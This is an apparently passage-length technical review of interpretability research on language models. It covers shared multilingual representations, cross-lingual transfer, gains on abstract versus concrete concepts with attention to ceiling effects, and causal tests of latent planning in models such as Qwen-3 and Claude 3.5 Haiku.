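If a model had one set of concepts for all languages, those concepts might still be English ones. Harrasse and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers read predictions from the middle layers of language models and found that English words appeared before words in the target language. Some researchers concluded that the models translate into English, work out the answer and translate back. Others found neurons and features that responded to several languages, which suggests a shared space that is not specific to any one language.

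Lindsey and colleagues found that middle-layer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to meaning in English, French and Chinese. But the features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French and Chinese equivalents, and answers in French or Chinese depended more on additional features for that language. The researchers describe the result as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

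A shared space can form without English in the training text. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal amounts, and found the same rise and fall in the multilingual score, with a peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12. The default language seems to depend on which languages are most common in the training data. When Riemenschneider and Frank activated neurons they had found with Spanish text, the fully trained BLOOM model generated text mainly in languages with a large share of its training data, especially English. Activating neurons found with Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili.

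"Thinking in English" therefore covers two claims. The evidence is against the claim that a model needs English concepts to relate other languages to one another. It supports the claim that a model trained mostly on English can express a concept more easily in English than in other languages. Probes and readings of predicted words may not distinguish the two, because a language-independent concept that is easiest to output in English will look like an English word in the middle layers.

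### Later models and larger models

The largest comparison of open models found that sharing increases from one release to the next. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 20 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as important for a language if removing it substantially changed the output for sentences in that language, and as shared if it was important for all six languages studied (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German). They measured sharing by dividing the number of shared neurons by the average number of important neurons per language that were not shared.

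This ratio rose steadily across successive models of similar size, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, released in February, June and September 2024. Size therefore can't explain the increase. Later models are usually trained with improved methods and on more and better text, including more text in languages other than English. Release date is a proxy for all of these differences.

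The ratio has a weakness as a measure of language independence. Chen and colleagues call a neuron "exclusive" if it is important for some of the six languages but not all, so a neuron that matters for every language except Swahili counts as exclusive in the other five. Better training in Swahili alone could move many neurons into the shared group.

Chen and colleagues also compared how much damage removing each group caused per neuron. In the Qwen1.5 models, the two groups mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, removing shared neurons increased the models' prediction error far more than removing the other group, often by several orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought, but the experiment doesn't show that. A neuron could be essential in every language because it represents meaning, or because it does some routine job that all text needs, such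 as keeping activations within a normal range. The persistent features in Pythia are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since removing them did great damage although many of them responded to broken characters.

In the same study, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had low, medium and high scores, respectively, on a measure based on this damage. The two smaller models are from Llama 3.2 and the largest is from the earlier Llama 3.1, so a trend towards higher scores in newer models can't explain this order. Three models are still too few to rule out chance.

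### Models that have read only one language

Languages might share representations because a model is trained on them together, or because people write about similar things in every language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by studying models that had each learned a single language. Their main set was the Goldfish family, which uses the same architecture for every language. They compared models for nine languages, each with 125 million parameters and trained on the equivalent of 1,000 megabytes of text. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other languages.

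The researchers gave each model translations of the same sentences and compared the activations with CKA, the measure of overall structure used in the Pythia experiment. The average similarity between two models was 0.78 when the sentences matched and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled one side. Similarity was higher for related languages, such as English and French (0.81), than for distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

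CKA can miss detailed differences, so Zhou and colleagues also matched individual sentences. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on a few thousand translated sentences and applied it to new ones. The nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible mappings did worse.

The rotated activations also affected another model's predictions. The researchers rotated the English model's activations for a country's name and inserted them into a German prompt about the capital of a different country. In 85% of cases, this raised the probability that the German model gave the inserted country's capital. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random activations in about half. Across the five target languages, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%. Raising a probability is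 a weaker result than changing the answer, but it shows that one model could use information from a model that had learned a different language.

These models share no features by construction, so a count of shared features would find almost none. But their concepts are arranged similarly, and a single rotation can align them. A small multilingual model could likewise arrange meanings in nearly the same way for French and English but represent them in different directions. Its feature overlap would then be low, even though it represented the same information with a similar structure in both languages.

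Among the Goldfish models, similarity grew with the amount of training text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had 39 million parameters and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes had 125 million, so two of the three increases came from more text alone. Five models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups had an average similarity of 0.71, no higher than the much smaller Goldfish models. These five models differ in language, data and design, so the comparison shows no effect of size but can't rule one out.

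### Transfer between languages in small models

If small models had separate knowledge for each language, they should do badly on questions in languages with little training text, even when they know the answer in English. Raw accuracy seems to confirm this, but small models know less in English too. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, developed a score that allows for the difference. They asked each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of several other languages. If s is the share of correct answers in the source language and t is the average share in the others, they fit the line t = ms through all the questions. The slope is

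m = Σ st / Σ s².

A slope m of 1 means that the model answers as well in the other languages as in the source language. Suppose a small model answers 10% of questions correctly in the source language and a large model answers 30%, and each gets 70% of those questions right in the other languages. Accuracy in those languages is then 7% for the small model and 21% for the large one, but m is 0.7 for both because they transfer the same share of their correct answers.

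Similarly, in GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI, accuracy on factual questions in languages other than the source rose from 18.0% at 20 billion parameters to 25.4% at 120 billion, while the slope stayed near 0.82. Transfer did improve in the Gemma 3 family, where the slope on a test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 0.58 at 1 billion parameters to 0.77 at 27 billion. However, the gap in accuracy between English and the other languages widened from 2.7 to 6.4 points.

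Four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters had slopes between 0.5 and 0.8, so Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer in small models is "not broken". They found that transfer improves with size more slowly than one would expect from raw accuracy, and that how a model is trained probably matters more than its parameter count. On the same test of knowledge and reasoning, the median slope was 0.75 for older models and 0.93 for newer ones. The margins of error are wide, often 10 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

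Answers are indirect evidence about representations, since a model could have learned the same fact separately in two languages. The factual questions reduce this problem because they come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. On these questions, transfer was better between languages that share a script (0.79) than between those that don't (0.62). The tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed almost no such gap. Names look different in another script, so the difficulty may lie in recognizing the person or place rather than in the concepts. This may also partly explain why the gain in Claude 3.5 Haiku was clearest for pairs with Chinese.

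### Weaker, and perhaps arranged differently

Of the four claims about smaller models, the evidence best fits "present but weaker". Features that respond to several languages exist in a model with 178 million parameters, so the claim that they are absent could only apply to smaller models, where the only evidence is a flat curve in a 4-layer network. The claim that small models have these representations but don't use them also looks wrong, at least above half a billion parameters, because changing the representations changed what BLOOM and EuroLLM wrote. Results from Anthropic's two models and three Llama models, along with the Gemma 3 slopes, all suggest that the representations are weaker in smaller models, but differences in training data could be the cause.

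Small models may show less overlap between languages partly because they represent the same concepts along different directions in each language. Early in training, BLOOM used different neurons for the same concept in different languages, and the monolingual models need a rotation before their concepts line up. Researchers could test for this in a small multilingual model by fitting a rotation between its French and English activations. If the rotation greatly improved the matching of translations in the small model but hardly helped in a large one, the small model would have the same structure in each language but not the same directions. If it helped little in either, the small model's low overlap would more likely mean that its concepts were noisier.

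The BLOOM models would suit a direct test of scale because they were all trained on the same multilingual text. Researchers could use one dictionary for all the sizes, subtract the overlap between unrelated paragraphs from the overlap between translations, and plot the difference against model size, separately for English with French and English with Chinese. They could repeat the measurement at several stages of training. If a small model late in training matched a larger one at an earlier stage, training would explain some of the difference that the two-model comparison attributes to size.

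## Comparing gains for abstract and concrete concepts

Another way to look for an effect of size is to separate concrete concepts from abstract ones. A concrete concept, such as "apple", refers to something people can see or touch, and an abstract one, such as "justice", does not, though the difference is a matter of degree. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) used a published list of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness on a scale up to 5.

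An abstract concept need not have an abstract representation, but it may be harder to learn without one. Texts about apples tend to share words such as "tree", "red" and "eat", while texts about a murder verdict, a tax dispute and an argument over sharing a cake share little except the idea of justice. A model that relies on shared vocabulary should therefore learn "apple" more easily than "justice". If larger models rely less on shared vocabulary, increasing model size should improve performance on abstract concepts more than on concrete ones.

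The test compares two gains:

advantage = (A_large − A_small) − (C_large − C_small)

Suppose a smaller model scores 60 on abstract concepts and 70 on concrete ones, and a larger model scores 70 and 80. Both scores rise by 10 points, so the advantage for abstract concepts, which is the abstract gain minus the concrete gain, is 0. An equal improvement on both could come from more training text or less interference between directions. A higher score on abstract concepts is therefore not enough to pass the test. The comparison also needs several model sizes from one family.

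### Word categories in Llama 3

Xiong (2026) made this comparison on activations in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. The paper used three concrete categories (animals, plants and food) and two abstract ones (events and cognition) from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses from general to specific. Each category had between 1,009 and 7,704 concepts. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated yes-or-no attributes for each category, such as "can fly" for animals, and labelled every concept for them.

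For each concept, Xiong averaged the last-layer activations over its tokens and synonyms, so "alsatian" counts towards "German shepherd". Xiong then found a direction for each attribute using nearly the same method as Marks and Tegmark's corrected mass-mean probe for truth, and set the cutoff halfway between the average scores of concepts with and without the attribute.

A concept is then a region of activation space. For example, "bird" might be the region above the cutoffs for both "has feathers" and "lays eggs". "Eagle" must meet these conditions and some others, so its region lies inside the one for "bird". A lattice is an ordering of this kind in which any two concepts also have a closest common generalization and a closest common refinement. Xiong tested how well the directions recovered the attribute labels and how well the regions recovered WordNet's hierarchy. The table gives F1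 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Category | Attributes | Attributes, random directions | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 45.3 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 47.3 | 70.4 |
| Food | 80.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
| Events | 71.5 | 48.6 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 50.1 | 69.6 |

Xiong then compared Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Scores for animals, plants and food rose consistently but modestly with size, while those for events and cognition rose much more. Xiong suggests that larger models use more of their capacity for abstract concepts. The larger gains for abstract categories are the pattern being tested for, but the small models also started with lower scores on those categories.

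### How a ceiling can create an advantage

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they have less room to improve on material that small models already handle well. Suppose a model's accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is its underlying skill. This is the same formula that turns a probe's score into a probability. Suppose also that the small model's z is 2 on concrete concepts and 0 on abstract ones, and that the larger model's z is higher by 1 on both.

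| | Small model | Large model | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 88% | 95% | 7 | 60% | 1 |
| Abstract | 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% | 1 |

Abstract concepts gain more than three times as much as concrete ones when gains are measured in percentage points. Concrete concepts gain more when the measure is the share of errors removed, and the two gain equally in underlying skill. All three comparisons use the same models, so the apparent advantage of abstract concepts comes from the choice of scale.

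Psychologists have long had this problem with experiments in which one factor seems to change the effect of another. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a simulated example of a company that offers mentoring to stop staff from quitting. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The drop is larger in percentage points for on-site workers but proportionally larger for remote workers. The paper also shows that a measuring scale with a maximum can make two groups appear to differ when they respond identically.

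If scores for abstract concepts rise while those for concrete concepts fall, abstract concepts gain more under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. The same is true if abstract concepts start below concrete ones and end above them. Xiong reports neither pattern, since every category improved and the concrete ones kept their lead.

The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference in gains a ceiling effect could explain. If we treat F1 like accuracy and add 0.5 to z in every category, F1 rises by about 6 points for animals, 8 for cognition and 9 for events. Equal improvement in z would then make the abstract gains up to one and a half times as large as the gain for animals, which is probably less than "much larger" implies.

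However, the highest achievable score may be well below 100, because GPT-4o's labels contain some errors and even a perfect probe would disagree with those. If label errors capped every score at 88, the 8-billion-parameter model would be 5.5 points from the maximum on animals and 16.5 points from it on events. Abstract concepts could then gain three times as much without any special benefit from size. If labels for abstract attributes contain more errors, which seems likely, the cap for events would be lower and the two categories would differ less in how much they could gain. Measuring how often people agree with the labels in each category would help estimate the caps.

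Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by choosing harder concrete concepts and easier abstract ones, so that the small model scores the same on both. They should select these concepts with one set of attributes and measure the gains with another. Otherwise, they will choose some abstract concepts because the small model scored high on them by luck, and the gains for those concepts will look too small.

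### The properties that models list

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) studied what models write about words by repeating two psychology experiments on 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, each model listed four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The prompt's example answer for "sympathy" is "hug, friends, joy, sun". "Hug" counts as something people can sense or do, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. Another language model sorted the answers into these four categories.

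For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers that fell into each of four categories. They then correlated the models' shares with people's shares within each category and averaged the four correlations. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.375, compared with an estimated 0.974 between two groups of people. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people.

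The language model that sorted the answers agreed with a human expert on only 67% of them. But when the researchers sorted the answers of three models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.014, far too little to explain the gap.

The second experiment is directly relevant to comparing gains because it tests both abstract words (236) and concrete words (119). For each word, the model gives five clues that would help someone guess it. The experiment also uses different categories. The best score for abstract words was 0.361, compared with 0.909 between people. Scores for concrete words ranged from 0.287 to 0.531. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each open family.

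| Family | Parameters (billions) | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 0.178 → 0.232 | 0.344 → 0.469 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 0.309 → 0.259 | 0.423 → 0.447 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 → 8 | 0.218 → 0.317 | 0.316 → 0.417 |
| Qwen 3-VL | 4 → 30 | 0.186 → 0.237 | 0.352 → 0.452 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 → 120 | 0.212 → 0.181 | 0.287 → 0.401 |

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap for abstract words does not shrink with size. Within these families, the average gain was about 0.02 for abstract words and 0.09 for concrete ones, so concrete words gained more, the opposite of Xiong's result. A ceiling cannot explain the smaller gain for abstract words, because every score is far below the agreement between people. In Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, the abstract score fell while the concrete score rose, and rescaling the scores cannot remove that difference. The evidence is still noisy.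 The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.348 on abstract words and 0.393 on concrete ones, which is higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on abstract words but lower on concrete ones.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) also found that parameter count had limited influence on how closely models' similarity judgements matched those of humans. In the test, 77 open models with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters judged which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 concrete objects. Instruction tuning was among the strongest predictors of a close match. Results were similar for 213 emotion words.

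### The same models asked for ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues found a very different pattern when they named the property to be rated. The 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, emotion or time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. The paper gives two estimates of how closely people agree with each other, 0.89 and 0.78, so 0.76 is either fairly close to the limit set by human agreement or almost at it.

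In this comparison, sensory dimensions gained most from size. In Llama 3.1, the correlation for colour, taste, touch, shape and sound rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion. For emotion and other internal dimensions, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.75. Small models were already close to the limit on internal content, so a ceiling effect may explain why concrete content appeared to gain more.

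Gemma 3's internal score rose from 0.59 at 4 billion parameters to 0.76 at 12 billion, then hardly changed at 27 billion (0.78). The researchers' description of the internal and social scores as flat across sizes is therefore not quite right for this model family, which seems to have reached its limit early.

### Ratings and brain activity

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) also compared ratings, and added recordings of brain activity. Twenty people and five models rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten dimensions. The researchers ranked the models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 through DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, the researchers treat the ranking as a stand-in for general capability.

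Models higher in the ranking agreed better with people on eight dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, attention, causality and drive (goals and needs). The exceptions were emotion (p = 0.083) and animacy, or how much a word relates to living beings (p = 0.211). Agreement improved on both concrete and abstract dimensions, so the results show no general advantage for either.

The exceptions are less certain than they seem. The emotion result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, so it may not differ reliably from a trend that met it. The tests also used 100 values, one for each pairing of a model with a human rater, but only five models, so they give little evidence about whether the trend would hold for other models.

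For the brain recordings, one person told eight stories aloud and 22 others later listened to them. Hong and colleagues used the word ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. They measured the overlap between a model and people as

overlap = R²(human ratings) / R²(human and model ratings).

If the human ratings explain 0.8% of the variation in listeners' activity and adding one of the model's dimensions raises this to 1%, the overlap is 0.8. An overlap near 1 means the model's ratings add almost nothing to the human ones. Random ratings would also add nothing, so the overlap alone does not show that a model is accurate. But each model's ten dimensions together predicted listeners' activity about as well as the human ratings, and better than random ratings.

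Overlap rose with the model's rank for every dimension except emotion and causality. Emotion had the lowest overlap, so a ceiling cannot explain why it did not improve. Hong and colleagues suggest that text alone may not convey how feelings contribute to shared understanding. The models also differed in training data and tuning, so their rank may not reflect size.

### Why the three results are compatible

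Each study would measure something different about a word such as "funeral". Xiong would test whether a model's activations for the word fall on the correct side of the cutoff for an attribute such as "involves a group of people". Chlapanis and colleagues would ask a model for associations with the word and check whether it lists feelings such as grief about as often as people do, or mostly lists related words such as "ceremony". Hong and colleagues would compare the model's rating of how emotional the word is with people's ratings, and test what the model's rating adds to predictions of brain activity.

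A larger model could distinguish funerals from other events more accurately and still list "ceremony" before "grief". Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters shows a similar gap. Its answers had an average correlation with people's of 0.71 when it rated words, but 0.375 when it listed associations for abstract nouns. The words a model writes first also depend on its training text and tuning, so a better internal representation may not change them.

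Sparse autoencoders gave further evidence of the split in a small model. Chlapanis and colleagues found features in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. When they set a feature for internal states to a high value in the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of internal states among its answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. The model could therefore produce more answers of this kind, although it rarely did so without the intervention.

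The studies also judge correctness differently. Xiong compared activations with GPT-4o's labels, while the other two groups compared models with people. A model could represent "funeral" the same way across wordings, formats and languages and still differ from people in what it associates with the word. A poor match with human associations is therefore weak evidence that the model's representation is not abstract.

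## Testing whether a model uses the representation

A probe can find a concept in a model's activations that the rest of the model never uses. For truth directions and the internal game board, researchers tested whether the model used the representation by changing the activations and checking whether the output changed as predicted. The same method now provides the main evidence on the harder question of whether larger language models choose a word well before they write it.

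### Information that goes unused

Each layer adds its results to the activations and passes on most of what it received, so information can stay readable after the model has stopped using it, and some of it may never have been useful. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on a task in which a particular linguistic property could not help. Probes still recovered the property about as well as from models trained on a task that involved it.

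*Amnesic Probing* (2020) deleted one property at a time from a model's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. Deleting grammatical dependencies lowered accuracy by 87.0 percentage points, while deleting the labels for named entities, such as people and places, lowered it by only 10.8. Probes could also find phrase markers, but the model did not use them to predict words. Deleting some properties removes more of the activations than deleting others, so the study also deleted random directions for comparison.

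A model can also fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026) traced this gap through the layers of Llama 3.3 70B in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They generated 28 conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from school student to professor, who never stated their credentials. A probe predicted the partner's level from the activations just before the model's next turn. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing, and was close to 25% by layer 40.

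To test use, they compared conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise. They added the difference in activations to one of them (the target) at a chosen layer and calculated

effect = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is the probability that a probe at the last layer gives to the other (source) conversation's level. An effect of 0 means the change disappeared on the way, and 1 means it arrived in full. It was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Part of this rise is unsurprising, because a change made near the last layer passes through fewer layers that could erase it. But the output showed the same pattern. Changes in late layers replaced about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, and changes at layer 8 replaced almost none.

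This result comes from one model and a small, artificial set of conversations, but it suggests that intervening at the layer where a probe scores highest can mislead comparisons between model sizes. If the model starts to use the information only in later layers, the intervention will fail and the representation will look unused.

### Features, circuits and three ways to change them

A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input:

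z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the neurons' input, ĥ is the predicted output, and z is the list of feature scores. The function f sets negative scores to zero. As in an autoencoder, the columns of D are the features' directions, and W, b and c are learned numbers.

Researchers can then trace how much each feature raises or lowers later features and the scores of possible next tokens. These effects link the features into a network called a feature circuit. To make the effects add up, researchers fix how the attention heads move information between tokens on one prompt and add back the transcoder's errors. The circuit therefore describes only that prompt and leaves out how features change which tokens the attention heads attend to, so its explanation still needs testing in the original model.

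The test changes the scores from z to z′ and adds D(z′ − z) to the neurons' output. If a feature for "accountant" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 2, it contributes (1.2, 1.6).

| Intervention | New scores | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | "accountant" 0 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Amplify it five times | "accountant" 10 | (4.8, 6.4) |
| Replace it with "baker", direction (0.8, −0.6), from another prompt | "accountant" 0, "baker" 3 | (1.2, −3.4) |

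Switching a feature off tests whether the model depends on it in normal operation, although other features may supply the same information and hide the effect. Amplifying a feature tests whether it can drive the output, even on prompts where the model fails, but may push the model into a state it never reaches on its own. Replacing one feature with another allows the most specific prediction. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They replaced its features for Texas with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and it answered "Sacramento", which general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce.

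### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that the model does not write down. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

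A probe's success at predicting a future word does not show that the model plans forward or backward. For example, the later numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable, but a model can write them without a plan. Forward planning can also occur without backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backward.

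### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example of both kinds of planning comes from a March 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The circuit showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, so the model had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

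When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "habit" doesn't need the "like a" that sets up a comparison with an animal. The interventions worked only at the line break. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Sometimes the resulting line made less sense, as when one about a chatbot became "who tried to be helpful and green".

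Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. The experiment also covered a single closed model, so it can't show whether planning depends on size. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activations into written descriptions, which indicate that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also settles on "rabbit" in advance. But a description, like a probe, does not by itself show that the model uses the information.

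### "A" or "an" in five sizes of Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen compared instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their main task requires planning only one word ahead. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", and the model has a basis for choosing "an" only if it already represents the noun.

Of their 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77%. The researchers therefore measured recall for each article, which is how often the model chose that article when it was the correct one. Recall of "a" was above 0.8 at every model size. They also tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" because one dog remains.

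| Parameters (billions) | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" | Planning features when the answer is "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | 0 (always "a") | Fails | Very few |
| 4 | Intermediate | Just below chance | Many if the model is right, far fewer if wrong |
| 8 | Higher, but not above 0.8 | Perfect | Many if the model is right, far fewer if wrong |
| 14 | Above 0.8 | Perfect | Many in both cases |

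Lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. Given the correct article, even the small models usually produced the intended noun. In the counting task, they subtracted correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

The researchers looked for planning features among those active at the last word of the prompt, choosing ones that either directly raised the score of the planned word or responded strongly to texts containing it. On prompts where a model had correctly chosen "an", switching these features off lowered the probability of "an". On prompts where it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying their activations by five greatly raised the probability of "an", including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features occasionally did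 some harm, and amplifying random features did not help.

Most of the planning features' effect on the choice of article passes through intermediate features, which the circuits suggest are features for writing "a" or "an". The researchers tested this because the direction of the "accountant" feature might happen to overlap with the direction for the token "an", so that amplifying the feature makes "an" more likely. They changed the planning features while holding all the other features at their original values. Switching the planning features off then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. When the researchers amplified planning features in the middle of simple stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put an article before it. So the features appear to represent the noun, and the model uses them to choose an article when the sentence calls for one.

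Another objection is that a model could treat "an accountant" as one long word and so need no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "there is 1 dog", which is much less plausible as a single unit. The test also assumes one intended noun per description, so a model that was about to write "a bookkeeper" would count as wrong even though its article fit the noun it had planned. This could explain some of the failures on "an", but not those on "is", because a subtraction has only one answer.

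Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "three loaves of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. In tests on ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced one sentence's planning features with another's and checked whether the measure word changed to match. The success rate generally rose with model size, from about 20% to 52%.

### A sharp threshold from a gradual push

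Amplification can show whether a representation is weak or absent, because multiplying an activation of zero by five leaves it at zero. It worked in the middle-sized models on prompts they had got wrong, so the planning features were active on those prompts but too weak to change the answer. The researchers call these mechanisms nascent. Under the four claims about smaller models, the representation in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models is present but weaker, and the table shows that it is also unreliable. It may be absent from the two smallest models.

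As with the count of active concepts in Pythia, recall can jump even if the planning features strengthen gradually. Suppose a model favours "a" by 3 points by default and writes "an" only when the planning features push towards it by more than that. If the push varies between prompts in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, four successively larger models with average pushes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have recall of "an" of 0%, 2%, 50% and 98%. The average push grows by 1 point at each step, but recall rises by only 2 percentage points in the first step and by 48 in each of the next two.

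The Qwen-3 results are consistent with this picture but don't prove it, because only five sizes were tested and the smallest models had hardly any planning features. The threshold also varied by task, from 8 billion parameters for "is" to 14 billion for "an". When the models had to choose between "el" and "la" in Spanish, their recall of "la" never rose above 0.6 and they had few planning features. The base models did slightly better than the tuned ones on "an", but no base model up to 14 billion parameters achieved high recall of "is". Any size given for when planning emerges therefore applies only to one task and one kind of training.

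All the transcoders had 163,840 features, whatever the size of the model. A fixed number of features tends to describe a larger model less completely, which would make planning features harder to find in the large models. The researchers still found more of them there, which makes the trend more convincing.

### Little planning over a whole line

A couplet requires the model to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its circuits mostly resembled improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for that line's final sound were active, and the model then used that sound to select a word.

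To test for planning, the researchers suppressed those sound features at the end of the first line and amplified features taken from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the altered line and of the original line, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The two lines ended in the new rhyme about equally often, whereas the altered line should have done so more often if it had prepared for that rhyme.

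The largest models did show signs of planning a few words ahead. Some circuits contained a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified the feature for a word in the middle of a children's story, larger models more often wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted to it.

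Forward planning therefore began improving at smaller model sizes than backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is harder to learn, because the model needs a separate method for each kind of sentence, and that training does little to encourage it. During training, the text supplies the correct article even when the model would have chosen the wrong one, so a failure to plan affects only that one prediction.

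### Planning in smaller models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. In most models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed, although the smallest base models did much worse. In question answering, a similar intervention at the end of the question shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

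They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have favoured it. The models may prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words, which would explain the apparent conflict with the Qwen-3 couplets. For example, "bathed in golden" leads naturally to "light". In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme plan usually mattered only towards the end of the line.

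Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters plans in some tasks and improvises in others. Given the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so it was improvising. But it planned in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires a "1" late in the line of code. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote an earlier comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

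### The line break in three model families

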